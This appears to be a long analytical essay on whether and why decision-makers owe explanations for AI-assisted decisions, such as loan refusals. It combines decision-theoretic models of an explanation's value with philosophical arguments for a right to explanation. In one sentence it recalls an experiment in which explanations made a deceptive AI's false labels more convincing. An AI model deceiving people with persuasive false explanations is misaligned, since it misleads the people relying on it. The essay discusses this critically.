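Suppose a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who will not contest the refusal, reapply or mention it to anyone. No regulator will look at the case, and the lender will not change its practices. Many people would say the lender still owes this applicant its reasons. If so, explanations have some value that does not come from improving anyone's decisions.

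Some arguments for giving people reasons whatever they do next are still about decisions. A commenter on Jessica Hullman's blog post objected that subjecting people to a black box is at least a minor failure of respect for them. The commenter imagined an AI counselor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would be more likely to regret it. If the explanation is that the physics department mistreats women, some students might enroll out of indignation. The commenter thought the student should have the explanation even if it led to a worse decision by the counselor's measure. But a student who enrolls for that reason cares about something besides regret that the counselor's payoff left out, and the explanation helps her act on it. Hullman agreed that a full account of explanations should cover decision problems misspecified in this way.

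### Holding every choice fixed

The other kind of benefit is whatever the lender's explanation would still provide if everyone did exactly the same things with or without it, so it is not a means to later action.

"Everybody" has to include the lender before the refusal. A lender that keeps better records because it expects to explain itself has changed its conduct, so that benefit is excluded. Choices must also stay the same in every situation that might have arisen. An applicant who checks an accurate record and accepts the refusal has done nothing different, but seeing the record was useful because the applicant would have contested it if it had been wrong.

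With choices fixed in this way, explanations have no value for learning, catching errors, contesting decisions or deterring carelessness. They can still comfort the applicant, which is a real benefit, but a lie could do the same. Most philosophers and lawyers who defend a duty to explain do so for other reasons.

### Respect, self-advocacy and power

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separates three reasons for wanting explanations: to respect a person's autonomy and dignity, to help the person get a different result, and to let people debate whether a model's rules are justifiable. The second reason depends on later choices, and the third mostly does too. In one of the paper's examples, researchers found that a model of pneumonia risk treated asthma as protective, because asthma patients in the training data had received faster care. That discovery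 can save patients only if someone is allowed to act on it.

Respect is the reason for explaining a decision even to people who will not act on the explanation. Selbst and Barocas illustrate it with Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a faceless bureaucracy decides a man's fate without his participation or understanding. They accept that explanation has inherent value, but set that value aside as hard to measure or to compare with accuracy. They add that it gives little guidance on what kind of explanation to provide.

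Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) also starts from Kafka but builds on a more definite interest, "informed self-advocacy", which is the ability to have a say in the rules, adjust one's behavior to them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. Vredenburgh argues that this interest is important enough to ground a right in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, provided that explanations protect it better than the alternatives do and impose only tolerable burdens. In one example, Washington, D.C., introduced a model in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The city fired some of them, and they could find nobody to explain why.

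This right mostly serves to help people act. When the Australian government used an algorithm to detect overpaid benefits, it spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, and so wrongly accused people with irregular work. Once campaigners publicized the method, people could correct mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own cases. If the information had not changed what people did, no mistakes would have been corrected.

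Vredenburgh cites the common view that punishment is legitimate only if people had the opportunity to follow the rules. Someone who would have broken a secret law anyway can still complain that they never had that opportunity. Answering this complaint requires publishing the rules in advance, so a feature attribution that arrives with the refusal comes too late.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, treats the duty to explain as owed to the public rather than to the individual. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. Even someone who uses power for good ends must use it in the right way (procedural legitimacy) and have the right to use it (proper authority). Lazar argues that when the stakes are high and the power amounts to governing, reasonably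 competent citizens must be able to find out whether it meets both standards. They can do so only if those in power can explain their decisions.

Part of Lazar's argument concerns later action, because citizens who don't know how officials use their power cannot challenge or replace them. The rest does not depend on what people do next. Lazar holds that relations between people depend partly on how those people understand them, so someone who cannot tell whether others are treating them as an equal does not have an equal's standing. Lazar also describes a town that deputizes 100 litter constables through a secret computer draw and keeps no record. Since no constable can show that they have authority, Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any.

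In the comparison closest to the fixed-choices test, a person obeys a horoscope in everything and does well by luck. Lazar thinks this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they were right. By analogy, a community that relies on models nobody understands governs itself less fully, even if every decision turns out the same. This seems right, but it leaves open how much self-determination is worth when the outcomes are identical.

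Lazar's argument also offers a refused loan applicant less than it first appears to, because a lender could satisfy it without telling the applicant anything. The duty is mainly to be able to explain the system as a whole if the public asks. An earlier draft, *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, adds that explanations can go to the public's representatives when wider disclosure would let people game the system. The draft also distinguishes companies that govern on the public's behalf, such as platforms that enforce copyright, from companies that merely operate with its permission. The second group, which probably includes ordinary lenders, may not face the same procedural standards.

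Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe the people affected by their decisions duties of consideration, both epistemic and practical, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. For example, a loan officer who refuses an applicant because of a score that nobody at the lender can interpret may not have considered the applicant properly, even if the refusal is correct. Any such wrong is complete once the officer decides, whatever anyone does later. It depends on how well the officer understood the case when deciding, so an explanation sent to the applicant afterwards cannot undo it.

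### A separate term in the payoff

Decision theory can represent a duty of this kind. Let m stand for how the lender really reached its decision, and let D(z, m) equal 1 if the explanation z gives the applicant a true and intelligible account of m, and 0 otherwise. If an unexplained refusal counts as a loss of w, the payoff becomes

U(a, s, z) = u(a, s) − w · 1[a = refuse] · (1 − D(z, m))

The second term depends on the explanation itself. It penalizes the lender for not explaining a refusal, instead of rewarding it for explaining one, because a reward could tempt the lender to refuse more people so that it could explain more refusals.

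The lender with a benchmark of 0.85 refuses half of its applicants. If w is 0.04, the ideal agent's average payoff without explanations is 0.85 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.83. True explanations raise it by 0.02, to 0.85, although the agent refuses exactly the same people.

That rise is not information gain, which is still zero because nobody chooses a better action. The 0.02 comes entirely from the added term.

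The two quantities can also come apart in the other direction. Suppose a friend at the lender leaks the true reason to the applicant. The applicant now has all the information that an official explanation would have contained, but the lender has still not given its reasons. Or suppose the lender sends its code and the applicant's file. An ideal agent could work out the reason from these, but for an ordinary applicant, a box of code is hardly an answer. (Whether adding such terms empties the framework of content is a separate question.)

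### Why a false reason would not do

In an ordinary decision problem, a false signal does harm by leading someone to the wrong action. Vredenburgh objects to false explanations on this ground, arguing that people who believe them change their behavior without getting closer to their goals, or fail to hold decision-makers to account. When choices are fixed, a lie has the same practical effect as the truth, so it does no harm of this kind. But a lender that invents a reason still fails in its duty to the applicant. Truth therefore matters to the duty even when it affects no choice, which is why D depends on m as well as on z.

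Giving a false reason may be worse than giving none. Suppose it is k times as bad, and the lender's explanations are true with probability r. The expected loss is then (1 − r)kw from explaining and w from silence, so the lender should explain only if r exceeds 1 − 1/k. The explanation must be more than 50% likely to be true if a false reason is twice as bad as silence, and more than 80% likely if it is five times as bad.

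Current methods may not meet a high threshold. Babic and Cohen argue in a *Minnesota Law Review* article that the prevailing approaches to explainable AI often cannot reveal the actual reasons behind an automated decision. An explanation also needs to be more than literally accurate. A lender that deliberately chose its SHAP comparison data to hide the role of postcode, as in the earlier example, would be withholding its reasons even though its statements were true.

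### Feeling fairly treated

Explanations tend to make decisions seem fairer to people, but that may not show that an explanation fulfills the duty. Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To Justify or Excuse?*, pooled 54 independent samples and found that explanations strongly affected judgments of fairness. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, studied automated loan decisions and randomly varied how many kinds of explanation each group saw. The amount of information significantly affected whether people thought they had received an adequate account of the decision.

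*It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage* (Binns and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on decisions such as loan approvals and insurance quotes. The style of explanation affected people's sense of justice mainly when the same person saw several styles. When each person saw only one, differences between the scenarios outweighed any effect of style.

Even a large effect would be weak evidence that anyone had fulfilled a duty. In the samples that Shaw and colleagues pooled, excuses worked better than justifications. An excuse denies full responsibility, as when a manager blames outside circumstances, while a justification defends the decision as right. Someone who owes reasons for a decision seems to owe a justification, so an excuse may be less adequate even if it soothes people more.

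People sometimes accept reasons with no content at all. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had experimenters ask to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. Some gave no reason, some gave a real one (being in a rush), and some gave an empty one (having to make copies). The share of people who agreed was:

| Reason | Request to copy 5 pages | Request to copy 20 pages |
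|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked only for the small favor, and the experiment measured compliance, not fairness. A loan refusal is more like the large favor, so applicants may well notice when a letter gives an empty reason. But a false reason can look as substantial as a true one. In the earlier experiment on news headlines, explanations made a deceptive AI's false labels more convincing.

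Fairness ratings can also fall for good reasons. An applicant who learns that a lender refused them because of their postcode may think the decision less fair than before, and the explanation will have served its purpose. Lenders that chose explanations by their fairness ratings would avoid giving this one.

An experiment could get closer to the duty by giving people true, false or empty reasons for a loan refusal they cannot change and asking how fair the lender had been. It would then reveal which reasons were false. If people lowered their ratings after learning this, it would show that they think, on reflection, that truth matters apart from its consequences. That would still be evidence about what people believe others owe them, and philosophers would not accept it as settling whether the duty exists.

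### What the lender owes

An instrumentalist would set w to zero, arguing that people want reasons because reasons nearly always help, and that they keep wanting them even in artificial cases where reasons can't help. Lazar considers the related argument that a patient would rather have a mysterious treatment that works than an explicable one that works less well. Lazar replies that medicine has controlled trials, trustworthy doctors and patients whose interests match their doctors', whereas a court using a model to decide on bail may have none of these. The court can never learn, for instance, what a detained defendant would have done if released. This is a good reason to want explanations in court, but it is largely instrumental, because the explanation stands in for missing safeguards. Lazar also makes a stronger claim, that people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.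 Most of the disagreement is about whether that still seems true if nothing the dictator does would change.

Those who reject the instrumental view can still disagree about the size of w. Suppose an explainable model would reduce the lender's benchmark from 0.85 to 0.83, and the lender would refuse half of its applicants either way. The lender should then switch only if w is above 0.04, but the arguments for the duty do not give a value for w. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations sometimes serve important moral functions, but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Their position allows w to be large in some settings and negligible in others.

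A different objection is that human decision-makers do not meet this standard either. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, ask whether critics apply a double standard, since people often rationalize their decisions after the fact. Lazar answers that an official can state which procedure and evidence led to a decision, and who had the authority to make it, without describing any private motive. A deployer could state the same things about a model's decision. The objection therefore counts against demands to know what every parameter does, but not against a duty to give the kind of reasons institutions already give. If loan officers' stated reasons are often false, the officers also fail to meet that duty. Vredenburgh's argument applies to opaque bureaucracies as well as algorithms, so it involves no double standard.

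*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* challenges the duty on different grounds, arguing that asking for the reasons behind a decision treats its source as a rational being, which an automated system is not. This is a good argument against looking for reasons inside the model. But people at the lender chose what the model would predict and where to set the threshold for refusal, and they can give their reasons.

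Perhaps, then, the lender owes a justification of the refusal instead of an explanation of the model. It could show that 85% of applicants with the same income mark default, without mentioning the model. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, observes that most research on explainable AI treats explanation as a way for people to assess whether a decision is justified, which would make justification the goal. Lazar objects that a justification shows only that the outcome was acceptable, not how the decision-maker reached it or what gave them the right to decide. A lender that refused someone because of their postcode might truthfully point to the person's low income, which would have justified the refusal but was not the reason for it. When a decision was wrong, there is no justification to give, yet that may be when people most need an explanation.

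The applicant therefore seems to be owed the lender's actual reasons and some defense of them. Vredenburgh asks for a high-level statement of the rules and the main reasons in their favor, with free experts to help people use it. Selbst and Barocas want an account of how the developers built the model, because a description of the model alone cannot show why it has the rules it does. An applicant can't learn from a SHAP score of −0.25 for income why the lender cares about income, why it drew the line where it did, or who made that choice. Someone could firmly believe that lenders owe people reasons and still think that a feature attribution is a poor way to give them.

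## How much a richer decision problem can capture

Hullman and colleagues would accept most of these purposes into their framework. They hold that decision theory can formalize any use of an explanation, as long as there is a true state that somebody is uncertain about. They already treat debugging and auditing this way. Learning, contestation and accountability seem to fit too, since each involves a fact that somebody doesn't know and a choice that depends on it.

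Writing down a decision problem is useful because it requires stating who is choosing, between what, and what would count as choosing well, whereas a purpose such as "understanding" can be claimed whatever an experiment finds. It also reveals facts that are hard to guess. In a later version of their paper, Hullman and colleagues split the value of a case's features into the part that the explanation carries by itself, R(Z) − R(∅), and the part that remains in the features, R(X) − R(Z). For a model that detects heart problems in chest X-rays, similar past cases carried more of the value than LIME or SHAP scores did. In the audit for toxic training data, three sparse-autoencoder features carried about 96% of the value, so an ideal auditor would have gained little from also reading the text that the model wrote.

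### Enlarging the problem

The general construction keeps the formula for the rational benchmark and makes its ingredients bigger. Let ω stand for everything unknown: the outcomes of present and future cases, the model M, and the relation θ between features and outcomes. Let a be a plan for every decision the agent will face, including how to respond to later signals, and let U(a, ω) be the total payoff. The evaluator also needs a prior π over all of this. The enlarged benchmark is

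R⁺(V) = Σᵥ π(v) maxₐ Σ_ω π(ω | v) U(a, ω)

and the explanation's information gain is R⁺(X ∪ Ŷ ∪ Z) − R⁺(X ∪ Ŷ).

This gain can be positive because the explanation depends on the model M, which is now part of the unknown state. The explanation is therefore no longer a garbling of what was already on the screen.

Two further extensions require more than adding terms to a sum. The first covers several decision-makers. When a regulator, a lender and an applicant all make choices, each responds to the others, so the evaluator cannot maximize over one person's plan. Instead, the evaluator usually looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody would want to change only their own, and there may be more than one. The second extension lets the payoff depend on the explanation itself, which is needed to represent a duty to give reasons, though the resulting benefit is not an information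 gain.

| Purpose | What the evaluator adds to the problem | What the evaluator must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The unknown relation θ and later decisions | A prior over θ, the number of later decisions, how many of them people will make without the AI |
| Spotting a failing model | The unknown model, a possible change in conditions, the option of replacing the model | The chance of a change, the accuracy of the fallback, how often explanations are right |
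| Recourse | The model's response to an altered file, the applicant's choice of what to alter | A prior over models, the cost of each alteration |
| Contesting a decision | Possible errors in the record, the applicant's choice to challenge | The error rate, the cost of a challenge, how often reviewers correct errors |
| Holding the deployer to account | The deployer's choice of how much care to take, the regulator's rule | What carelessness saves, the largest possible fine, how easily deployers can doctor explanations |
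| Giving people reasons they are owed | A term for the reasons themselves | The size of that term, a test of what counts as an adequate reason |

The evaluator must also specify what else people will see, because the values of signals don't simply add up. Guo and colleagues give an extreme example in which the state is whether two random bits differ. Neither bit has any value alone, but together they reveal the state.

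### Inputs that decide the answer

Many of the entries in the last column are guesses, and the answer can depend on them. Suppose that perfect explanations would cost the lender 0.02 per application and that their only purpose is to reveal whether its model relies on the postcode mark. With manual review as the fallback, they are worth buying only if the chance that the mark has stopped working exceeds about 54%. A lender who puts that chance at 40% will value the explanations at nothing, while one who puts it at 80% will value them at 0.065, over three times their cost. Neither has made an error, and data from before the change cannot show which is right.

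The freedom to choose the payoff causes more trouble. Software could show the result of a coin toss beside each prediction. The toss is worthless for lending, but if the evaluator makes it the unknown state and awards 1 for guessing it, the display has an information gain of 0.5. The same method would credit randomly highlighted words, or anything else the agent could not already work out. A milder version is easier to miss. A study might ask participants how the model weighs its inputs, show some of them a list of the weights, and count their higher scores as evidence that the explanation is useful.

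A defender can also enlarge the decision problem after a study has failed, by arguing that explanations that didn't improve decisions in an hour-long experiment might have done so over a year or after a shift in the data. The split between information gain and behavioral loss doesn't prevent this, because it is true by definition and no experiment can refute it. An experiment can only refute a prediction derived from a decision problem fixed in advance.

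Guo and colleagues made such predictions in their preregistered experiment. Their 421 participants each estimated the prices of 12 houses alone and then again with one of two AI models. The researchers had disguised two of the six features by relabeling and rescaling them, so that people could make little use of them. One model used all six features, with noise added to hold down its accuracy, and the other used only the four that people could interpret. Their average errors were almost the same, at 14.3% and 14.5%. But for an ideal agent who already had the human estimates, the first model would reduce the error by 4.61 percentage points and the second by 2.00. The researchers predicted that people would do better with the first model, and that a display of where its extra information came from would help most. The reductions in people's error, in percentage points, were:

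| Shown with the prediction | Model with more to add | Model with less to add |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| SHAP scores | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| SHAP scores and the new display | 6.94 | 5.31 |
| All participants | 6.24 | 5.96 |

As predicted, the display beat SHAP scores alone with the first model (p = 0.002). The prediction about the models had less support, since the overall difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.555) and the model with less information to add came out slightly ahead in two of the three conditions. Perhaps people could use the extra information only when the display highlighted it. That explanation is plausible, but it is a claim about people and could not have been derived from the ideal agent's calculation.

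Two reanalyses of older data lend some support. Guo and colleagues examined 34,783 predictions from 1,088 people on four tasks, and calculated how much the AI's advice could add to human judgment on each. It could add most on judging art and detecting sarcasm, where people also improved most. The other two tasks did not follow the predicted order, and four tasks is a small sample. Hullman and colleagues looked at an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive, and four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. They found that most of the explanations could add almost nothing to people's own judgments, and argue that the framework would have predicted the disappointing result, though they applied it only after the result was known.

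To avoid tailoring an enlarged problem to favor the explanation, researchers could register the state, actions, payoff, data and number of later decisions before a study begins, along with a result that would count against the explanation. They could ask the people who face the decision to set the payoff, since a developer has an interest in choosing one that makes the explanation look good. When nobody knows an input, such as the chance of a change, it is better to report the value at which the explanation becomes worthwhile (54% for the lender) than to pick a number.

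### Many payoffs, one distribution

A hospital may not have one payoff that everyone agrees on, because doctors may weigh a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older patients. Guo and colleagues handle this uncertainty about the payoff more systematically, by comparing signals across all payoffs at once. They use the ranking from Blackwell's theorem, known as the Blackwell order.

Nobody can check every decision problem, but when the state has only two values, it is enough to check a simple family called V-shaped scoring rules. In the lender's terms, let s be 1 if the applicant would default and 0 otherwise, let p be the agent's probability of default, and let μ be the threshold above which the agent refuses. For thresholds up to one half, the payoff is

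- ½ + ½ (s − μ) / (1 − μ) if p > μ, so that the agent refuses
- ½ − ½ (s − μ) / (1 − μ) otherwise, so that the agent approves

With μ = 0.25, refusing someone who would default earns 1 and approving them earns 0. Approving someone who would repay earns 2/3 and refusing them earns 1/3. A bad loan therefore reduces the payoff by three times as much as a wrong refusal. Higher thresholds use the mirror image of this rule.

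The name comes from the graph of the best expected payoff against p, which is lowest at μ, where the agent is indifferent, and rises in a straight line on either side. In any decision problem with a two-valued state, the corresponding graph is a convex curve, and any convex curve can be built by adding V shapes and a straight line. The straight line doesn't affect the comparison, because an ideal agent's beliefs average to the prior under any signal. A signal that does at least as well at every threshold therefore does at least as well for every payoff.

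Two signals may have no order at all. Compare the lender's income mark, which is right 85% of the time, with a fraud flag that appears for 40% of applicants who would default and for nobody who would repay:

| Refuse if the chance of default exceeds | Value of the income mark | Value of the fraud flag |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.067 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.350 | 0.200 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.022 |

A cautious lender should prefer the income mark, but a lender who refuses only near-certain defaulters should prefer the flag, because a bad income mark never makes that lender sure enough to refuse.

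Guo and colleagues got a clearer result with five models that detect heart problems in chest X-rays. They tested thresholds in steps of 0.01 on 12,229 images, and a vision transformer came first at every threshold. A hospital with the same mix of patients could choose it without deciding how bad a missed diagnosis is.

This analysis varies the payoff but holds the joint distribution fixed, so it addresses only one of the questions that the enlarged problem raises. On the lender's old data, the income model and the postcode model tie at every threshold, although only one of them would still work if the postcode mark changed. The method is also harder to apply when the state includes several possible models and several possible relations between features and outcomes, because there are then more than two states and a single threshold no longer describes the agent's choice.

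In a reply under her blog post, Jessica Hullman allows a class of decision problems that leaves open "the scoring rule or evaluation distribution". But requiring an explanation to help under every distribution would be too strict, because the class would normally include a world where nothing changes and the explanation is worthless. For the lender, it would be more informative to report how the explanation's value rises with the chance of a change.

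### When the listener's decision is unknown

A person who explains something often doesn't know what the listener will do with it. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, build a philosophical theory around this situation. In their account, an answer to a "why?" question has to cite an actual cause, and its goodness is

Goodness = listener's expected reward after the answer − listener's expected reward without it

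Both terms of goodness are evaluated in the actual world, so goodness can be negative even when the answer is true. An ideal agent's information gain is never negative because it is an average over every way the world might have been.

In one of Harding and colleagues' examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, who also has a thatched roof, asks Alice why. He considers four possibilities equally likely: thatch alone causes such fires, drought alone does, both are necessary, or either is enough. Replacing his roof has a utility of 0. Keeping it has a utility of 1 if drought alone causes such fires and −1 otherwise. In fact, both were necessary. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" are therefore both true, and each rules out one possibility. Harding and colleagues argue that the answer about thatch is better because Bob's decision depends on it.

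With these payoffs, though, a perfectly rational Bob would replace the roof before hearing either answer, because keeping it has an expected payoff of −0.5, and neither answer would change his mind. The answers differ in value only if he chooses somewhat erratically, like the misoptimizing agent of Hullman and colleagues. Under the simplest version of the paper's choice rule, he has a 62% chance of replacing the roof without an answer, 73% after hearing about the thatch and 58% after hearing about the drought, so the answer about the drought harms him even though it is true. If keeping a harmless roof had a payoff of 4 instead of 1, even a rational Bob would benefit from the answer about the thatch, because he would otherwise have kept the roof.

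If Alice doesn't know which of several decisions Bob faces, she can weight the reward from each one and add them up. Suppose he may replace the thatched roof or move somewhere wetter. If the decisions are equally likely and equally important, mentioning the thatch is as useful as mentioning the drought. If he already knows that drought causes fires, she should mention the thatch. Harding and colleagues can therefore explain why people prefer explanations that cite something new, without making novelty part of the definition.

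When Alice cannot even list the possible decisions, they substitute what they call a manipulation game. The listener chooses one variable to change and, in each possible set of background conditions, scores a point if changing it could reverse the fact in question. Suppose a refused loan applicant doesn't know which mark the lender's model follows. An attribution is worth as much to the applicant in this game as it was in deciding which mark to improve, although the game doesn't assume that the applicant plans to improve a mark.

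This limits the freedom to invent payoffs. Critics of an earlier theory by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that, with a suitably contrived idea of relevance, anything could explain anything. Harding and colleagues reply by fixing the relation as causation and letting only the listener's interests vary. They consider a fatal carriage crash, which a physician attributes to hemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to faulty brakes and a planner to tall shrubs at the turning. All four cite parts of the same causal story to audiences with different decisions to make. But an evaluator who infers the audience's decision from the explanation can still defend any of the four, so the evaluator has to specify the audience before judging the explanation. The manipulation game avoids this problem by using the same scoring rule for everyone, but it does not account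 for whether an applicant could really change their postcode, and it gives no credit for discovering that a refusal was wrong.

The theory also assumes that the speaker knows the truth and wants to help, so the listener can learn from what the speaker chose to mention. In another example, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, finds him cross, and wonders whether Charlie also minds that Bob forgot his birthday. If Alice mentions only the lateness, which Bob already knew about, he can conclude that the birthday wasn't a cause, because she would have mentioned it if it were. Similarly, a loan applicant who reads that income was the reason for a refusal may conclude that postcode played no part. That inference is unsafe if the lender chose the explanation to protect itself, or if software lists the top feature by a fixed rule, regardless of what the applicant needs to know.

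### Benchmarks for a hurried reader

Each of these extensions adds something to the decision problem. A different approach is to make the ideal agent less powerful. The zero-value result assumes that computing is free, and *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates what this leaves out with encrypted messages. In the standard theory of information, intercepted messages reveal a great deal about an opponent's plans even if nobody can decrypt them. The paper instead measures what an observer can use. If 𝒱 is the set of prediction rules available to the observer, the usable information in X about Y is

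I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y | ∅) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

where H_𝒱 is the lowest average prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, that any rule in 𝒱 can achieve. Decrypting the messages raises this quantity, although the decrypted text is a garbling of the original.

The same idea applies to payoffs. Suppose a loan file has three marks. Each is good for 70% of applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would default, independently of the others. The model predicts repayment if at least two marks are good. A repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 4, so the officer should approve only if the chance of repayment exceeds 80%. That chance is 93% with three good marks and 70% with two, so an ideal agent approves only applicants with three good marks.

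Now suppose the officer has time to take in the prediction and one other item on the screen. Without an explanation, the best rule is to check a single mark and approve if both it and the prediction are favorable. With a one-line explanation stating whether all three marks supported the prediction, the officer can match the ideal agent. The last row imagines what a trial with real officers might find:

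| Average payoff per application | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal agent | 0.1175 | 0.1175 |
| Best possible hurried officer | 0.0125 | 0.1175 |
| Real officers | 0 | 0.0700 |

If the benchmark is the ideal agent, the explanation adds no information and behavioral loss falls from 0.1175 to 0.0475. If the benchmark is the best hurried officer, the explanation adds 0.105 of information and behavioral loss rises from 0.0125 to 0.0475. The officers improve by 0.07 under both benchmarks. The second benchmark is more useful to a designer because it shows that the officers missed a third of what someone with their limited time could have gained from the explanation.

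Whether an explanation creates information is therefore partly a matter of definition. The 2020 paper holds that computation can create usable information, so the usual rule that processing data cannot add information no longer applies. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses the same measure but maintains that processing only makes existing information more usable, which is consistent with the rule. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer. It also challenges the idea that the order of data does not affect the information in it. A beginner, for example, may learn more from the same explained cases in one order than in another. But the measure was designed for choosing training data for machines, and nobody has yet shown that it predicts what people learn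 from explanations.

These measures still leave the evaluator free to choose what the officer is assumed to be able to use. An evaluator who assumes that officers can read explanations but not files will find almost any explanation valuable, so the officer's limits need the same evidence and advance registration as the payoff. The measures also don't account for changing conditions. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that people who estimate usable information in practice assume that the data used to choose the best rule and to test it come from the same distribution.

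### Decisions that nobody can write down in advance

An analyst could keep enlarging the decision problem. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* gave Bayesian decision theory its best-known axioms, recognized that taking "look before you leap" literally would require a person to choose one plan for their whole life, allowing for everything that might happen. He thought this absurd. People instead analyze simplified problems that leave out most distinctions, which Savage called small worlds. He could offer no general rule for choosing a small world, so the choice depends on judgment and experience.

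An explanation may be useful because it brings up something the original decision problem left out. A commenter on Hullman's blog post imagined a surgeon whose AI advises against an operation because the surgeon has performed it too seldom. If the surgeon had been considering only whether to operate, the explanation would bring to mind a third option, referring the patient to a more experienced colleague. A Bayesian agent could not have calculated the explanation's value in advance, because referral wasn't among its options. Afterwards, anyone can add that option and find that the explanation was very valuable. Decision theory can describe nearly every benefit of this kind in retrospect, but that is much less helpful to someone who has to decide beforehand whether to pay for explanations.

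Another reader described a customized version of ChatGPT that takes people through accounting problems, explaining each step and asking questions. By the end, the user has described the situation far more clearly than at the start. Hullman replied that this sounded like explanation, but that analyzing its value would require specifying the possible actions, the information available, the scoring rule and a representative set of cases. That is hard to do for this tool, because part of its purpose is to help users find out what their problem is.

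*AI and Actor-Specific Decisions*, a 2025 paper by Felin, Mari Sako and Hullman, identifies a class of decisions that resist such treatment. They are forward-looking, individual, heavy on reasoning, and experimental, meaning that someone has to act in the world to generate the relevant data. The paper offers these criteria as a test of which decisions people should not delegate to AI. The criteria matter for explanations because a benchmark needs a joint distribution, and a lender considering a loan to a business unlike any before it has no representative cases from which to estimate one. The lender can still form a subjective probability of success and choose accordingly, as Savage's theory allows, but an outside evaluator has no way to check whether the benchmark was right.

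Hullman and colleagues conceded in the 2025 version of their paper that decision theory may be ill-equipped to describe some roles of explanations. In her reply to the commenter with the surgeon example, Hullman pointed to the paper's last paragraph, on misspecified decision problems. She added that most vague research on explainable AI was not exploring such cases, and that the researchers seemed to struggle to state clear goals even for tasks that suited optimization. The main text of the later version no longer has that closing paragraph. It recommends a worst-case analysis over a range of payoffs when the decision problem is ambiguous. That would help a hospital whose staff cannot agree on how bad a missed diagnosis would be, but not a surgeon who hasn't thought of referring the patient.
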